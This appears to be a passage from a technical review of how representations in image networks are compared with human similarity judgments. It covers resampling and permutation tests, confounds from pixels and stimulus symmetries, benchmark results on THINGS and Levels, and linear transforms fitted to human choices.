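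To compare two networks, researchers should score both on the same draws and take the difference between the scores. Otherwise, one network could get an easier draw than the other, which could hide a real gap or create a false one.

Participants are also a sample, so when each has a separate similarity matrix, as in arrangement studies, one can resample participants as well as images. Resampling both at once overstates the uncertainty because the resulting variance, V_b, counts measurement noise three times. The variance from resampling participants alone, V_p, and the variance from resampling images alone, V_i, each count it once. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by using 2(V_p + V_i) − V_b, which counts the noise once. Mehta and Bonner could not resample participants because the SPoSE embedding pools everyone's choices, so their intervals reflect only the uncertainty from sampling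 classes.

Another approach accounts for the overlap between pairs in the score. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) works out how the errors in different entries of a matrix are correlated and adjusts for those correlations before comparing matrices, a step known as whitening. This makes it easier to tell models apart. The whitened score is the same as linear CKA unless the distances are also corrected for noise.

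For the simpler question of whether two matrices are related at all, researchers use a permutation test. They shuffle the image labels of one matrix, moving its rows and columns together, and recompute the correlation thousands of times. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

Shuffling the entries one by one would be wrong because it would break up the groups of similarities that share an image. In the four-class example, none of the 23 other ways to label the network's matrix reaches 0.83. The best of them, which swaps dog and cat, gives 0.71. So p is 1/24, or about 0.04, which is the lowest value possible with four classes. The toolbox of Nili and colleagues requires at least 20 images for this test.

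### Similarity inherited from the images

A significant correlation is easy to obtain. Schütt and colleagues note that correlations tend to be positive even between very different systems, because images that are physically alike tend to be alike in any representation. For example, two photographs of pale objects on a dark background have similar pixels, so even a network with random weights will usually map them to similar features.

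Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, show how misleading this can be. They made two random networks by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained one. On 20 small photographs, the first-layer features of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a copy trained further on similar photographs scored only 0.95, though they should have had far more in common.

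Their remedy is to subtract the part of each similarity matrix that the pixels predict. If K⁰ is the similarity matrix of the raw images and K is the network's, they replace each entry of K with

Kᵢⱼ − αK⁰ᵢⱼ, where α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)².

This value of α minimizes the sum of the squared remainders. After the correction, the two random networks scored 0.43 and the two related ones 0.72. In the version for RSA, K and K⁰ both contain squared distances, and the score is the Spearman correlation between the remainders.

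The correction works best in early layers. Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested at each of eight depths whether these pairs were more similar than pairs of random networks. At the second depth, corrected RSA identified all of the trained pairs, while ordinary RSA identified at most 28%, depending on how the team had made the random networks. From the fourth depth on, neither version identified any. The correction may therefore help less in comparisons with people, which mostly use late layers.

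Correcting for pixel similarity also needs careful interpretation when one of the matrices comes from human judgments. People judge similarity partly by colour and shape, so the correction removes part of what they reported. A match that remains afterwards reflects more than pixel similarity, but if the match shrinks, the network and the people may still have agreed on visible properties.

An untrained baseline is simpler and works at any depth. The researcher repeats the same steps, including the choice of layer, on the same network with its random starting weights. The resulting score indicates how much agreement comes from the images and the network's design alone. Mehta and Bonner include this baseline throughout. In one comparison, with recordings from the macaque's primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, it scored higher than every trained network. Without the baseline,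 a reader could have credited the trained networks' scores there to learning.

### Symmetries in the stimuli

Symmetries in the stimuli can also cause two networks that do a task equally well to have different similarity matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, illustrate this with four model neurons that respond to directions on a circle and have preferred directions 90° apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle φ can change the similarity matrix, but it doesn't affect performance on any task that treats all directions alike, provided the readout rotates with them.

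Changing φ changes the similarities. For test stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the dot product is sin φ cos φ between neighbours and zero between opposites. At φ = 0, all four stimuli are completely dissimilar, while at φ = 45°, neighbours have a similarity of 0.5.

The change can even reverse an odd-one-out choice. With stimuli at 0°, 50° and 100° and one neuron preferring 25°, the similarity is 0.82 between the first two stimuli and 0.64 between the last two, so the odd one out is 100°. Turning the neurons by 50° swaps the two values and makes 0° the odd one out. A rank-based score would not have shown the change with the four evenly spaced stimuli, because neighbours stay more similar than opposites at every φ between 0° and 90°. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth warn more generally that the choice of test stimuli can mask or exaggerate the effect.

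They also prove that the similarity matrix stays the same for all stimuli, and the problem cannot arise, exactly when the change in the features is a rotation or reflection of the whole feature space. Some networks have this property by design, but most do not.

For other networks, the researcher can apply the same transformation, such as a mirror reversal or a small shift, to every test image and recompute the matrix. If the score changes, part of it depends on an arbitrary alignment between the features and the images. Averaging the matrices over all the transformations removes that dependence. In the circle example, the averaged similarity depends only on the angle between two stimuli and no longer on φ. The effect on comparisons with people is probably smaller, because photographs of objects are less symmetrical than directions on a circle. Chairs, for example, are rarely photographed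 upside down.

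## How well unmodified networks match people

Most unmodified networks match human similarity judgments better than chance, but they fall well short of the noise ceiling. Early studies compared a few classifiers on small sets of images. Later ones scored dozens of networks, which let researchers investigate why some match people better than others.

### The first classifiers

Peterson and colleagues correlated people's similarity ratings with the inner products of each network's features. Of their four ImageNet classifiers, VGG came closest to people on all six image sets. Its similarities explained 58% of the variance in the ratings of animals but only 19% for furniture, equivalent to correlations of 0.76 and 0.44. Classification accuracy seemed to matter little, since most of the classifiers matched people about equally well even though VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet made at most about half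 as many errors as the older AlexNet.

Training on class labels seemed to improve the match with human judgments. BiGAN, a network trained to generate images without labels, did worse than SIFT and HOG, two hand-designed summaries of the edges and local patterns in a picture. Within AlexNet, the match improved with depth up to the penultimate layer, then fell at the class probabilities. This need not conflict with the later finding that logits often match people best, because the softmax pushes most of the thousand probabilities close to zero, which hides the differences between the logits.

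VGG lacked the clusters and taxonomy of the human ratings even for animals, where it matched people best. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik and colleagues, 2017) examined how much categories add, using the 92 images from the arrangement sessions described earlier. Fifteen people listed visual features of the images, such as "eye", and categories, such as "animal". Another 14 judged which labels applied to which images. Merging near-duplicates left 120 feature labels and 114 category labels. Two images counted as different on a label if it applied to only one of them.

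The team then fitted a weight to each label, and to each feature of each layer of AlexNet and VGG-16, and scored the predictions on held-out images. The last layer of each network beat nearly all the models built from visual features, and those based on colours, textures or contours did especially poorly. But the category labels beat every layer of both networks. The weights improved most of the late layers, so the unweighted features would probably have lost by more.

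The category labels had an advantage, however, because they came from people, and 15 of the 16 people who arranged the images reported sorting them by category. The winning model therefore included something close to the participants' own description of how they did the task.

### Objective and data matter more than accuracy or size

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues scored dozens of networks on the THINGS triplets. A network's ImageNet accuracy barely predicted its odd-one-out accuracy (correlation 0.099). AlexNet classified 57% of ImageNet photographs correctly and matched 50.5% of human choices. A large vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, classified 75% correctly but matched only 37.0%, little better than guessing.

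The odd-one-out format does not explain why better ImageNet classifiers were hardly any better at predicting people's choices. The team built 50,000 more triplets from CIFAR-100, each with two images from one of the dataset's 20 official groups and a third from another group. On these triplets, ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy had a correlation of 0.70, so better classifiers were better at pairing images from the same official group, such as two vehicles.

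Networks from different sources differ in many ways at once, so Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared networks that differed in fewer respects. These are some of their scores, without any fitting to human answers:

| What varies | Network | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | ResNet-50, label smoothing | 77.6% | 45.8% |
| | ResNet-50, penalty on large logits | 77.7% | 47.7% |
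| | ResNet-50, plain cross-entropy | 76.9% | 50.9% |
| | ResNet-50, cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| Architecture | Inception-V1 | 73.6% | 50.4% |
| | ResNet-101 | 78.6% | 50.9% |
| | NASNet-L | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| Training data | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 72.1% | 37.5% |
| | ViT-B/32, ImageNet-21K | 79.2% | 44.7% |

Networks trained with the four objectives were within one percentage point of each other on ImageNet but differed by up to seven points in how well they matched human choices. The three architectures differed by up to seven points on ImageNet but by about one point in matching human choices.

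Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class slightly below one and spreads the difference evenly over all the classes. A network shown a dog is therefore trained to treat "lizard" and "fern" as equally wrong, which may be why smoothing harms the match with people. Cosine softmax computes the logits from the angles between an image's features and the rows of W. Training then acts directly on angles, which the cosine similarity in the odd-one-out test also measures. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test either explanation.

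The training objective also mattered for networks trained without class labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 scored 47.3% and 47.9%. They learn to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar features and different photographs dissimilar features. Barlow Twins and SwAV, which do not contrast different photographs in this way, scored about 42%, although they did better on ImageNet. Networks trained to solve jigsaws of image patches or to recognise how far a picture had been rotated scored just under 40%.

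Making networks wider or deeper didn't improve their match with human similarity judgments, and the match was unrelated to the number of parameters (a network's adjustable settings). A small vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored 40.3%, while the large one scored 37.0%.

More varied data did help. Three vision transformers gained about six or seven points when trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with roughly 21,000 classes. The images and the labels both differ in this comparison, so it cannot separate their effects. Another transformer, ViT-G/14, trained on about three billion images in roughly 30,000 classes, reached 53.9%. On the scale where chance is 0 and the noise ceiling is 1, that is 0.61, compared with 0.52 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.11 for the large transformer trained on ImageNet.

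CLIP learns from hundreds of millions of captioned images by giving each image features similar to those of its caption. One of its largest versions, ViT-L/14, scored only 46.7%, less than AlexNet. Among networks trained on images and text, the better ImageNet classifiers tended to match people less well. Yet these networks were among the best once the team had fitted a linear transform, so their features must contain much of the relevant information in a form that plain cosines do not capture.

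The average also understates how well CLIP does on triplets that people agree about. Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE, the model of human choices described earlier, to sort the triplets by how much people would disagree about them. On the clearest triplets, CLIP and ViT-G/14 made almost no errors, while most networks trained on ImageNet alone got 10% to 30% wrong. CLIP must therefore make most of its errors on triplets where people are less certain.

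How well the networks matched people also varied by subject. On triplets where the answer depended on animals, image-and-text networks did well and ImageNet networks did worst. On vehicles, image-and-text networks were among the worst, and ResNets trained with cosine softmax were the best. One network can therefore match people better than another overall but worse on a particular kind of object.

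The general pattern also held outside the THINGS task. Training objective and data, but not architecture or size, affected how well networks matched the arrangements collected by Cichy and colleagues and by King and colleagues. These averages cannot show whether networks differ from people on broad groupings or on fine distinctions.

### Broad categories are the weak point

To separate the two, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments called Levels. *Nature* published the study in 2025. Levels has three kinds of triplet:

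- **Broad triplets** combine images from very different categories. One might show a lizard, a truck and a loaf of bread.
- **Fine triplets** come from within a single category and turn on subtle differences.
- **Class-boundary triplets** test whether a network can tell where one category ends and another begins.

The networks included ViT classifiers; DINOv1 and DINOv2, which learn from images without labels; SigLIP, which learns from images and text much as CLIP does; and CapPa, which learns to write captions.

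| Triplets | Lowest reported score | Highest reported score | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.1% (ViT-B) | 57.4% (DINOv2) | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0% (ViT-B) | 62.9% (DINOv1) | 65.9% |
| Class-boundary | 70.4% (CapPa) | 93.7% (ViT-L) | 89.2% |

Classifiers did extremely well at class boundaries, which is what their training rewards. On broad triplets, the ViT-B classifier scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing. This fits the earlier argument that the cross-entropy loss doesn't determine how the classes are arranged relative to each other. In ViT-B's features, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds, whereas people grouped lizards with other animals.

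Networks can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, because Muttenthaler and colleagues scored them against the majority answer to each triplet, which is easier to predict than one person's answer. This explains how ViT-L could exceed human agreement on class boundaries. It also means the gap on broad triplets is wider than the comparison with human agreement suggests, since networks refitted using human judgments reached 65.7% to 68.6%.

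Fine distinctions were also difficult, but less consistently across networks. DINOv1 came within three points of human agreement, while ViT-B was almost 20 points below it. Classifier training rewards a network for ignoring differences between images of the same class, which may put classifiers at a disadvantage on fine distinctions.

The uncertainty of unmodified networks also did little to predict which triplets people found hard. The team measured each network's uncertainty by how close its three similarities were to each other, and compared this with how long people took to answer. The correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 for broad triplets, between 0.05 and 0.16 for fine ones, and between 0.21 and 0.43 for those at class boundaries.

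Adding language or more natural training images did not remove the mismatch with human judgments. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google models that handle both images and text, performed as well as or slightly better than the better vision networks at all three levels, but well below the networks refitted with human judgments. Networks trained on Ecoset, a photograph collection with classes chosen to reflect people's everyday surroundings, had severe difficulty matching people.

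### Training on eight classes

If networks fail mainly on broad categories, training them on broad categories might help. Mehta and Bonner tested this by training networks to sort ImageNet photographs into 2 to 64 classes instead of 1,000. They derived the new classes from the features of an existing network, such as CLIP, without asking anyone to label the images.

Mehta and Bonner created classes using principal components, which are the directions along which a set of points varies most. They computed the features of about 1.26 million photographs and found the first three principal components. They then split the photographs at the median of each component, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. A photograph above the median on the first component, below it on the second and above it on the third would get the label 101.

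With CLIP, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second separates big cats from fruit on branches. Each of the eight classes contains 94,000 to 221,000 photographs of very different things.

Mehta and Bonner then trained networks from random starting weights on these labels. Their main design resembled AlexNet. The comparison network had the same design and was trained on the same photographs with the same procedure, but it learned the usual 1,000 classes and so needed a larger output layer. They scored each network by using RSA to compare it with the SPoSE model of the THINGS choices.

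The networks with eight classes matched people clearly better than the one with 1,000. In an earlier version of the preprint, which scored 380 THINGS classes, the Spearman correlation was 0.576 for eight classes derived from CLIP and 0.392 for 1,000 classes. The eight-class network's similarities were closer to people's for 82% of THINGS classes and, on average, for every broad category. The advantage also appeared in a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, though Mehta and Bonner trained each architecture only once per number of classes.

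Networks trained with coarse labels on only ten photographs from each original class, or about 1% of the training set, matched people's similarity judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

The coarsely trained networks also matched human judgments better than every pretrained network tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, a recent network trained without labels on a much larger collection of images. Mehta and Bonner did not test these differences for statistical significance. The pretrained networks differed from the coarsely trained ones in design, data and training procedure, so this comparison cannot show that coarse labels caused the gap. The evidence for an effect of coarse labels comes from comparing networks that differed only in their labels.

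Even there, the training procedure may have widened the gap, because all the networks used label smoothing. In the ResNet-50 comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues, smoothing lowered a 1,000-class network's odd-one-out accuracy by about five points. If smoothing does less harm with eight classes, some of the advantage would come from smoothing rather than from the number of classes. Retraining the 1,000-class network without smoothing would show whether it does.

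Several control experiments bear on which coarse labels work:

- **Labels from pixels.** Mehta and Bonner applied the same splitting procedure to small versions of the photographs, so that the classes reflected colour and layout. The resulting networks matched recordings from higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did. Merely having few classes is therefore not enough for a good match with the brain.
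- **Handcrafted labels.** They also sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes by whether the object is natural or manufactured, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. A language model proposed the answers and the researchers corrected them. The results were similar to those with labels from pretrained networks.
- **Labels from WordNet.** When they replaced each class with a broader WordNet category, networks beat the 1,000-class one from ten classes upwards, but not with two, three or four.
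- **Fewer dimensions.** Reducing the 1,000-class network's features to their leading principal components did not reproduce the match of a coarsely trained network. Coarse training had arranged the images differently and had not merely discarded detail.

CLIP had already learned from a vast number of captions which differences between photographs matter, and its features determined how the photographs were divided into classes. The success of CLIP-derived labels therefore does not show that a network can learn human similarities from almost no information, even though a choice among eight classes carries at most three bits per photograph, compared with about ten for 1,000 classes. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the three-bit limit does not apply to "the knowledge embedded in the source model that shaped the partition".

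The handcrafted and WordNet labels don't depend on a pretrained vision network, but they contain human knowledge more directly. The labels derived from AlexNet may be more informative. AlexNet had learned only from ImageNet's photographs and their 1,000 class labels, without captions, yet networks trained on eight classes derived from its features also matched people better than the 1,000-class network did. The photographs and original labels were evidently enough to find useful broad groups, but training on all 1,000 classes didn't give those groups much weight in the final similarities.

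Another experiment by Mehta and Bonner supports the idea that coarse training changes how much weight a network gives to information more than how much information it contains. When they reweighted the features to predict activity in people's higher visual areas, the 1,000-class network no longer trailed the coarsely trained ones. Networks trained on eight classes came close to matching it, but coarse networks needed 32 classes to equal it. Mehta and Bonner did not run the equivalent test on the similarity judgments.

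The THINGS data mainly reflect superordinate categories, so they also favour a network that has learned to separate a few broad groups. The human similarity matrix has large blocks for groups such as animals and vehicles, and such a network should score well on it even if it confuses the members of each group. Its scores on the fine triplets of Levels would show whether its advantage on THINGS comes with worse performance on fine distinctions.

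### Features and answers in 2026

Recent tests cover image encoders and vision-language models. An image encoder only turns a picture into features, so researchers score it the same way as the networks above. A vision-language model passes an encoder's features to a language model, which can answer questions about the pictures. The answers depend on the features, how well the language model uses them, and what it has learned about the objects from text.

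Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, tested the image encoders of four versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP. People saw two pairs of pictures and chose the pair that was more similar. Unlike a triplet task, this one can compare pairs that have no picture in common. The encoders agreed with the majority on 58.5% to 63.5% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

The test contained only 100 comparisons between pairs of pictures, so each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The lowest score could be the result of guessing, and the differences between encoders are weak evidence that one matches people better than another. Participants also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Across all the comparisons, which included words as well as pictures, Cohen's kappa was 0.056 for items with two answers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is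 perfect agreement. A low score may therefore reflect unclear comparisons as much as poor features.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, ran a larger test of 15 encoders and 30 vision-language models, all on the same 500 THINGS triplets. The newest vision-language models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Athreya and Malladi computed cosines for the encoders in the usual way. They showed the vision-language models the three pictures side by side, numbered 1 to 3, and asked them to name the odd one out.

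The six encoders trained on class labels scored between 29.6% and 42.6%, with a margin of error of about four points. CLIP scored highest of the 15. In an earlier study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, a CLIP network scored lower than AlexNet and several ResNets. One likely reason is that that study used a classifier's logits whenever these matched people better than the penultimate layer. The two studies also used different triplets and different versions of the networks, so their scores are not directly comparable.

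Athreya and Malladi also tested a simpler kind of similarity by asking which of three chart colours was the odd one out. DINOv2 was the best encoder on this task, though only average for objects, and CLIP, which led for objects, was unremarkable. The study had four tasks, including recognising silhouettes and counting the colours in a chart, and the correlations between the models' rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. How well a network matches people on object similarity is therefore a poor guide to how well it matches them on other visual tasks.

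None of the seven open vision-language models, whose weights anyone can download, did better on the object triplets than a strategy of always answering "1". That strategy scores 39%, because the human choice happened to be in first position that often. Several small open models did give the same number almost every time. By contrast, ten of the 23 closed models beat CLIP, the best encoder, including even GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the closed group.

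Athreya and Malladi compare these scores with 86.3%, the THINGS ceiling for one person answering the same triplet twice. A model could match a group's most common answer more often than this, so the gap between a model's score and 86.3% is hard to interpret.

The answers also don't directly show how a model arranges images internally. LLaVA-1.5, one of the open models that failed, uses CLIP as its encoder. CLIP's cosine similarities predicted human choices better than those of any other encoder tested, but LLaVA's answers did no better than guessing a position. The useful structure was probably present in CLIP's features but lost before LLaVA produced its answer.

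A closed model's answers could also match people's judgments when its image features do not. Given a lizard, a dog and a fern, it could recognise all three and use what it has learned from text to pick the fern as the odd one out, even if its image features place the lizard closer to the fern than to the dog. To check for this, researchers would need to compute similarities from the model's features, which its developer does not make available.

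## Fitting a linear transform to human judgments

A network that places the lizard next to the fern may still hold the information that lizards are animals. Researchers can look for it by giving the network's features new weights, chosen so that the resulting similarities predict people's judgments, while the network itself stays as it is. The linear methods all compute the similarity of two feature vectors x and y as

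s(x, y) = xᵀMy = Σₖ Σₗ Mₖₗ xₖ yₗ,

where M is a square table with one row and one column per feature. With ones on the diagonal of M and zeros elsewhere, s is the ordinary dot product. The methods differ in which entries of M the human judgments can change.

### One weight per feature

Suppose a network has two features, one for how animate an object looks and one for leafy texture. A lizard has the values (1, 2), a dog (1, 0) and a fern (0, 2). The dot product is 4 for lizard and fern, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for dog and fern. The softmax that SPoSE uses to predict odd-one-out choices gives a probability of 0.94 that the lizard and the fern are the most similar pair.

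If we now give the animate feature a weight of 3 and the leafy feature a weight of 0.25, the similarity of lizard and dog rises to 3, that of lizard and fern falls to 1, and that of dog and fern stays at 0. The lizard and the dog are now the most similar pair, with a probability of 0.84.

No weights could do this if the network had no animate feature, because reweighting can only bring out differences already present in the features. The lizard and the fern would each have the single value 2 and the dog would have 0, so the dog's similarity to each of them would be zero whatever the weight. A positive weight would make the lizard and the fern the most similar pair, and a negative one would leave the dog's two pairs tied for most similar.

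Peterson and colleagues used this kind of weighting, in which M has one weight wₖ per feature on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The similarity is then Σₖ wₖxₖyₖ, so finding the weights is an ordinary regression problem. For each pair of images, the human rating is the value to predict, and the products of the two images' features are the predictors. The method, ridge regression, minimises

Σ (ratingᵢⱼ − Σₖ wₖ xᵢₖ xⱼₖ)² + λ Σₖ wₖ²,

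where the first sum runs over all rated pairs.

VGG, the best of their networks, has 4,096 features, so the regression has 4,096 weights to fit. Each image set contained only 120 photographs, which gave 7,140 rated pairs, fewer than two per weight. Without the second term, the regression could fit quirks of those particular photographs.

The penalty increases with the size of the weights. If two features have identical values for every image, weights of 1,000 and −999 predict the ratings exactly as well as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The penalty strongly favours the second pair, whose predictions also change much less if the two features differ slightly on the next image. To set λ, Peterson and colleagues fitted the weights on five sixths of the data, scored them on the remaining sixth, and kept the value that predicted best. The fitted weights improved the match on all six image sets.

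Applying a positive weight is equivalent to multiplying the feature by the square root of the weight, so the weight of 3 multiplies the animate feature by 1.73 and the weight of 0.25 halves the leafy one. Peterson and colleagues also allowed negative weights, which are harder to interpret because sharing a feature then makes two images less similar.

### A full matrix

One weight per feature works only if each useful distinction corresponds to a single feature. Suppose the network instead stores the sum and the difference of the animate and leafy values. The lizard becomes (3, −1), the dog (1, 1) and the fern (2, −2). These values hold the same information, and every dot product doubles, but no pair of weights, positive or negative, makes lizard and dog the most similar pair. With weights a and b, the lizard-dog similarity, 3a − b, would have to exceed both the lizard-fern similarity, 6a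 + 2b, and the dog-fern similarity, 2a − 2b. The first condition requires a + b to be negative, and the second requires it to be positive.

In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) argue that this problem is general. A classifier's last layer can undo any rotation of the features, so training does not push the axes to line up with anything people care about.

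A full matrix removes the problem because it can mix features before weighting them. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues multiplied every feature vector by a square matrix T and took the dot products of the results. This is the same as setting M = TᵀT. They turned the similarities into choice probabilities with the softmax and found the T that minimises

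−(1/n) Σ log p(chosen pair) + λ‖T‖²,

where n is the number of human choices and ‖T‖² is the sum of the squared entries of T.

The number of entries in the transform grows with the square of the number of features. It is 589,824 for a network with 768 features, about 4.2 million for one with 2,048, and about 16.8 million for one with 4,096. The fit used about 433,000 odd-one-out choices, so for most networks the transform had more parameters than there were judgments. These counts include some redundancy, because rotating all the transformed vectors together changes no similarity. With 768 features, M has only 295,296 distinct entries.

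Without the penalty, if everyone paired the lizard with the dog, fitting would keep increasing the weights, moving the predicted probability closer to 1. The penalty stops this growth once larger weights would increase the penalty more than they would improve the fit. It also shrinks every direction in feature space that does not help to predict the choices. With a very large λ, all similarities approach zero and the probability of every pair approaches one third.

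The improvement on THINGS was large for some networks and modest for others:

| Network | Training data | Before fitting | After fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50, plain cross-entropy | ImageNet | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| SimCLR | ImageNet without labels | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 38.3% | 50.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 44.6% | 56.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captioned images | 46.7% | 60.6% |
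| ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B (three billion labelled images) | 53.9% | 61.2% |

The fitted scores use the penultimate layer, except for CLIP, where they use the layer whose output is compared with captions. The unfitted scores for the ImageNet classifiers use the logits when those did better than the penultimate layer.

After the transform, all the image-and-text networks and ViT-G/14 scored about 60% to 61.5%, compared with 64% for VICE and a noise ceiling of 67%. On a scale where chance is 0 and the noise ceiling is 1, CLIP ViT-L/14 rose from 0.39 to 0.81, while VICE scored about 0.9.

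CLIP ViT-L/14 scored four points below the ResNet-50 before fitting and almost five points above it after. The ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet gained twelve points, but this only brought it level with the untransformed AlexNet. Either its features lack much of the information behind people's choices, or they hold it in a form that no linear transform can extract. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not try nonlinear transforms, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

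The logits matched human judgments better before fitting, but the penultimate layer nearly always did afterwards. That makes sense if the logits had only arranged the information better, because a fitted transform can rearrange the information in the penultimate layer too.

After the transform was fitted, larger networks and better architectures still had no advantage. The image-and-text networks were trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, yet their fitted scores were almost the same. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubt that more data of this kind would close the remaining gap.

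### Similarity that depends on direction

With M = TᵀT, the similarity of dog to lizard always equals that of lizard to dog. Attarian and colleagues removed this restriction by fitting every entry of M freely. In the example with the original two features, suppose M has ones on its diagonal and one other nonzero entry, also 1, which multiplies the first object's animate value by the second object's leafy value. The similarity of dog to lizard is then 3, and that of lizard to dog is 1.

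Their data suit such a model because the images play different roles. People saw a query photograph of a bird and chose which of two reference photographs was more like it. In other trials, they picked the two most similar out of eight, which yields 12 comparisons. The set had 208 photographs of 16 species and 112,784 comparisons. For a query q and references r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability of choosing r₁ is

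1 / (1 + exp[s(q, r₂) − s(q, r₁)]).

They compared increasingly flexible versions of M using VGG features. Unmodified features predicted 67.8% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Peterson and colleagues' method predicted 78.0%. A symmetric full matrix did better than any version with one weight per feature, and an unrestricted matrix did best, predicting 90.3%.

The unrestricted matrix had up to 16.8 million entries, about 185 for each comparison used in the fit. Attarian and colleagues did not penalize large entries and only stopped fitting once accuracy on the training comparisons levelled off. The model did not do worse on comparisons left out of the fit, although they had expected it to because of its size. Discarding half of the dimensions did not worsen the results either.

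The small number of photographs may explain part of this. As long as no photograph's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, a free M can give every ordered pair of the 208 photographs any similarity. There are 43,056 of these pairs, so although M has 185 parameters per training comparison, the model had about two comparisons for each value it could set independently. It could therefore also learn much of the table of bird similarities without finding a rule that applies to other birds, and its accuracy did drop on new photographs.

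Attarian and colleagues connect the advantage of the unrestricted matrix with Tversky's finding that human similarity judgments are asymmetric. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of asymmetry. A matrix of the form TᵀT is symmetric and never gives an image a negative similarity to itself, and the unrestricted matrix drops both conditions. Fitting a matrix constrained only to be symmetric would show how much of the gain comes from asymmetry.

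### Keeping an image's neighbours

A transform fitted to THINGS can improve the broad arrangement of classes while distorting the fine one. To predict the human choices well, it has to bring animals together and separate them from vehicles. Keeping a tabby cat apart from a Siamese barely improves the predictions, because random triplets seldom depend on such differences. A feature that distinguishes the two cats' coats still adds to the penalty on T, so its weight shrinks towards zero and the cats' representations become nearly identical.

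In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler and colleagues found the nearest neighbour of each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, using the features of a CLIP network, before and after applying the transform. The nearest neighbour stayed the same for only 12.2% of the photographs.

Their first remedy was to change the target of the penalty. They replaced λ‖T‖² with

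λ‖T − aI‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and a is the average of the diagonal entries of T. Where the human choices give no reason to alter a direction, the transform now keeps it at the common scale a instead of erasing it. With this change, 73.7% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour.

The second remedy, the gLocal transform (for "global" and "local"), adds a term that protects neighbours directly. For each ImageNet photograph i, it converts the cosine similarities cᵢⱼ with all the other photographs into probabilities:

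qᵢⱼ = exp(cᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(cᵢₖ/τ), with k ≠ i.

Lowering the temperature τ concentrates the probabilities on the closest photographs. For three photographs with cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.41, 0.37 and 0.22, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002.

The local loss is the average of −qᵢⱼ log q′ᵢⱼ over all pairs, where q comes from the original features and q′ from the transformed ones. It is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The full objective is

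(1 − α) × choice loss + α × local loss + λ‖T − aI‖²,

where the choice loss is the average of −log p(chosen pair) and α sets the balance between matching people and preserving neighbours. The local loss needs no human judgments, so it can use as many photographs as the researchers have.

The gLocal transform preserved the nearest neighbour of 76.3% of the photographs, only slightly more than the simpler remedy did, so most of the improvement came from changing the penalty's target. The transform still changed the broad arrangement of the images. The gLocal features resembled those from the unrestrained transform along the ten directions in which the images varied most, but stayed closer to the original features along the other 758.

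Preserving the neighbours barely reduced agreement with people. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the unrestrained transform predicted 60.13% of held-out THINGS choices and the gLocal transform 60.05%. Two transforms can thus match THINGS almost equally well while producing very different neighbourhoods, so the THINGS score is a poor measure of whether the fitted similarities are right at close range. The difference matters when the network has to learn new classes from five examples each. Its average accuracy on this task fell from 67.7% to 47.6% with the unrestrained transform and rose to 69.9% with gLocal.

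### Retraining the whole network

A linear transform can only use information that the features already contain. AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues introduced with the Levels dataset, changes the features themselves. Training a whole network directly on THINGS works badly because the human choices in THINGS involve so few images that the network can overfit to them. AligNet therefore uses these choices to build a teacher model, which labels a much larger set of images.

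The teacher is a large version of SigLIP with a fitted affine transform, Tx + b (a linear transform plus a constant vector). SigLIP has 1,152 features, so T and b together have about 1.3 million parameters. As in the gLocal work, the penalty pulls T towards a multiple of the identity matrix.

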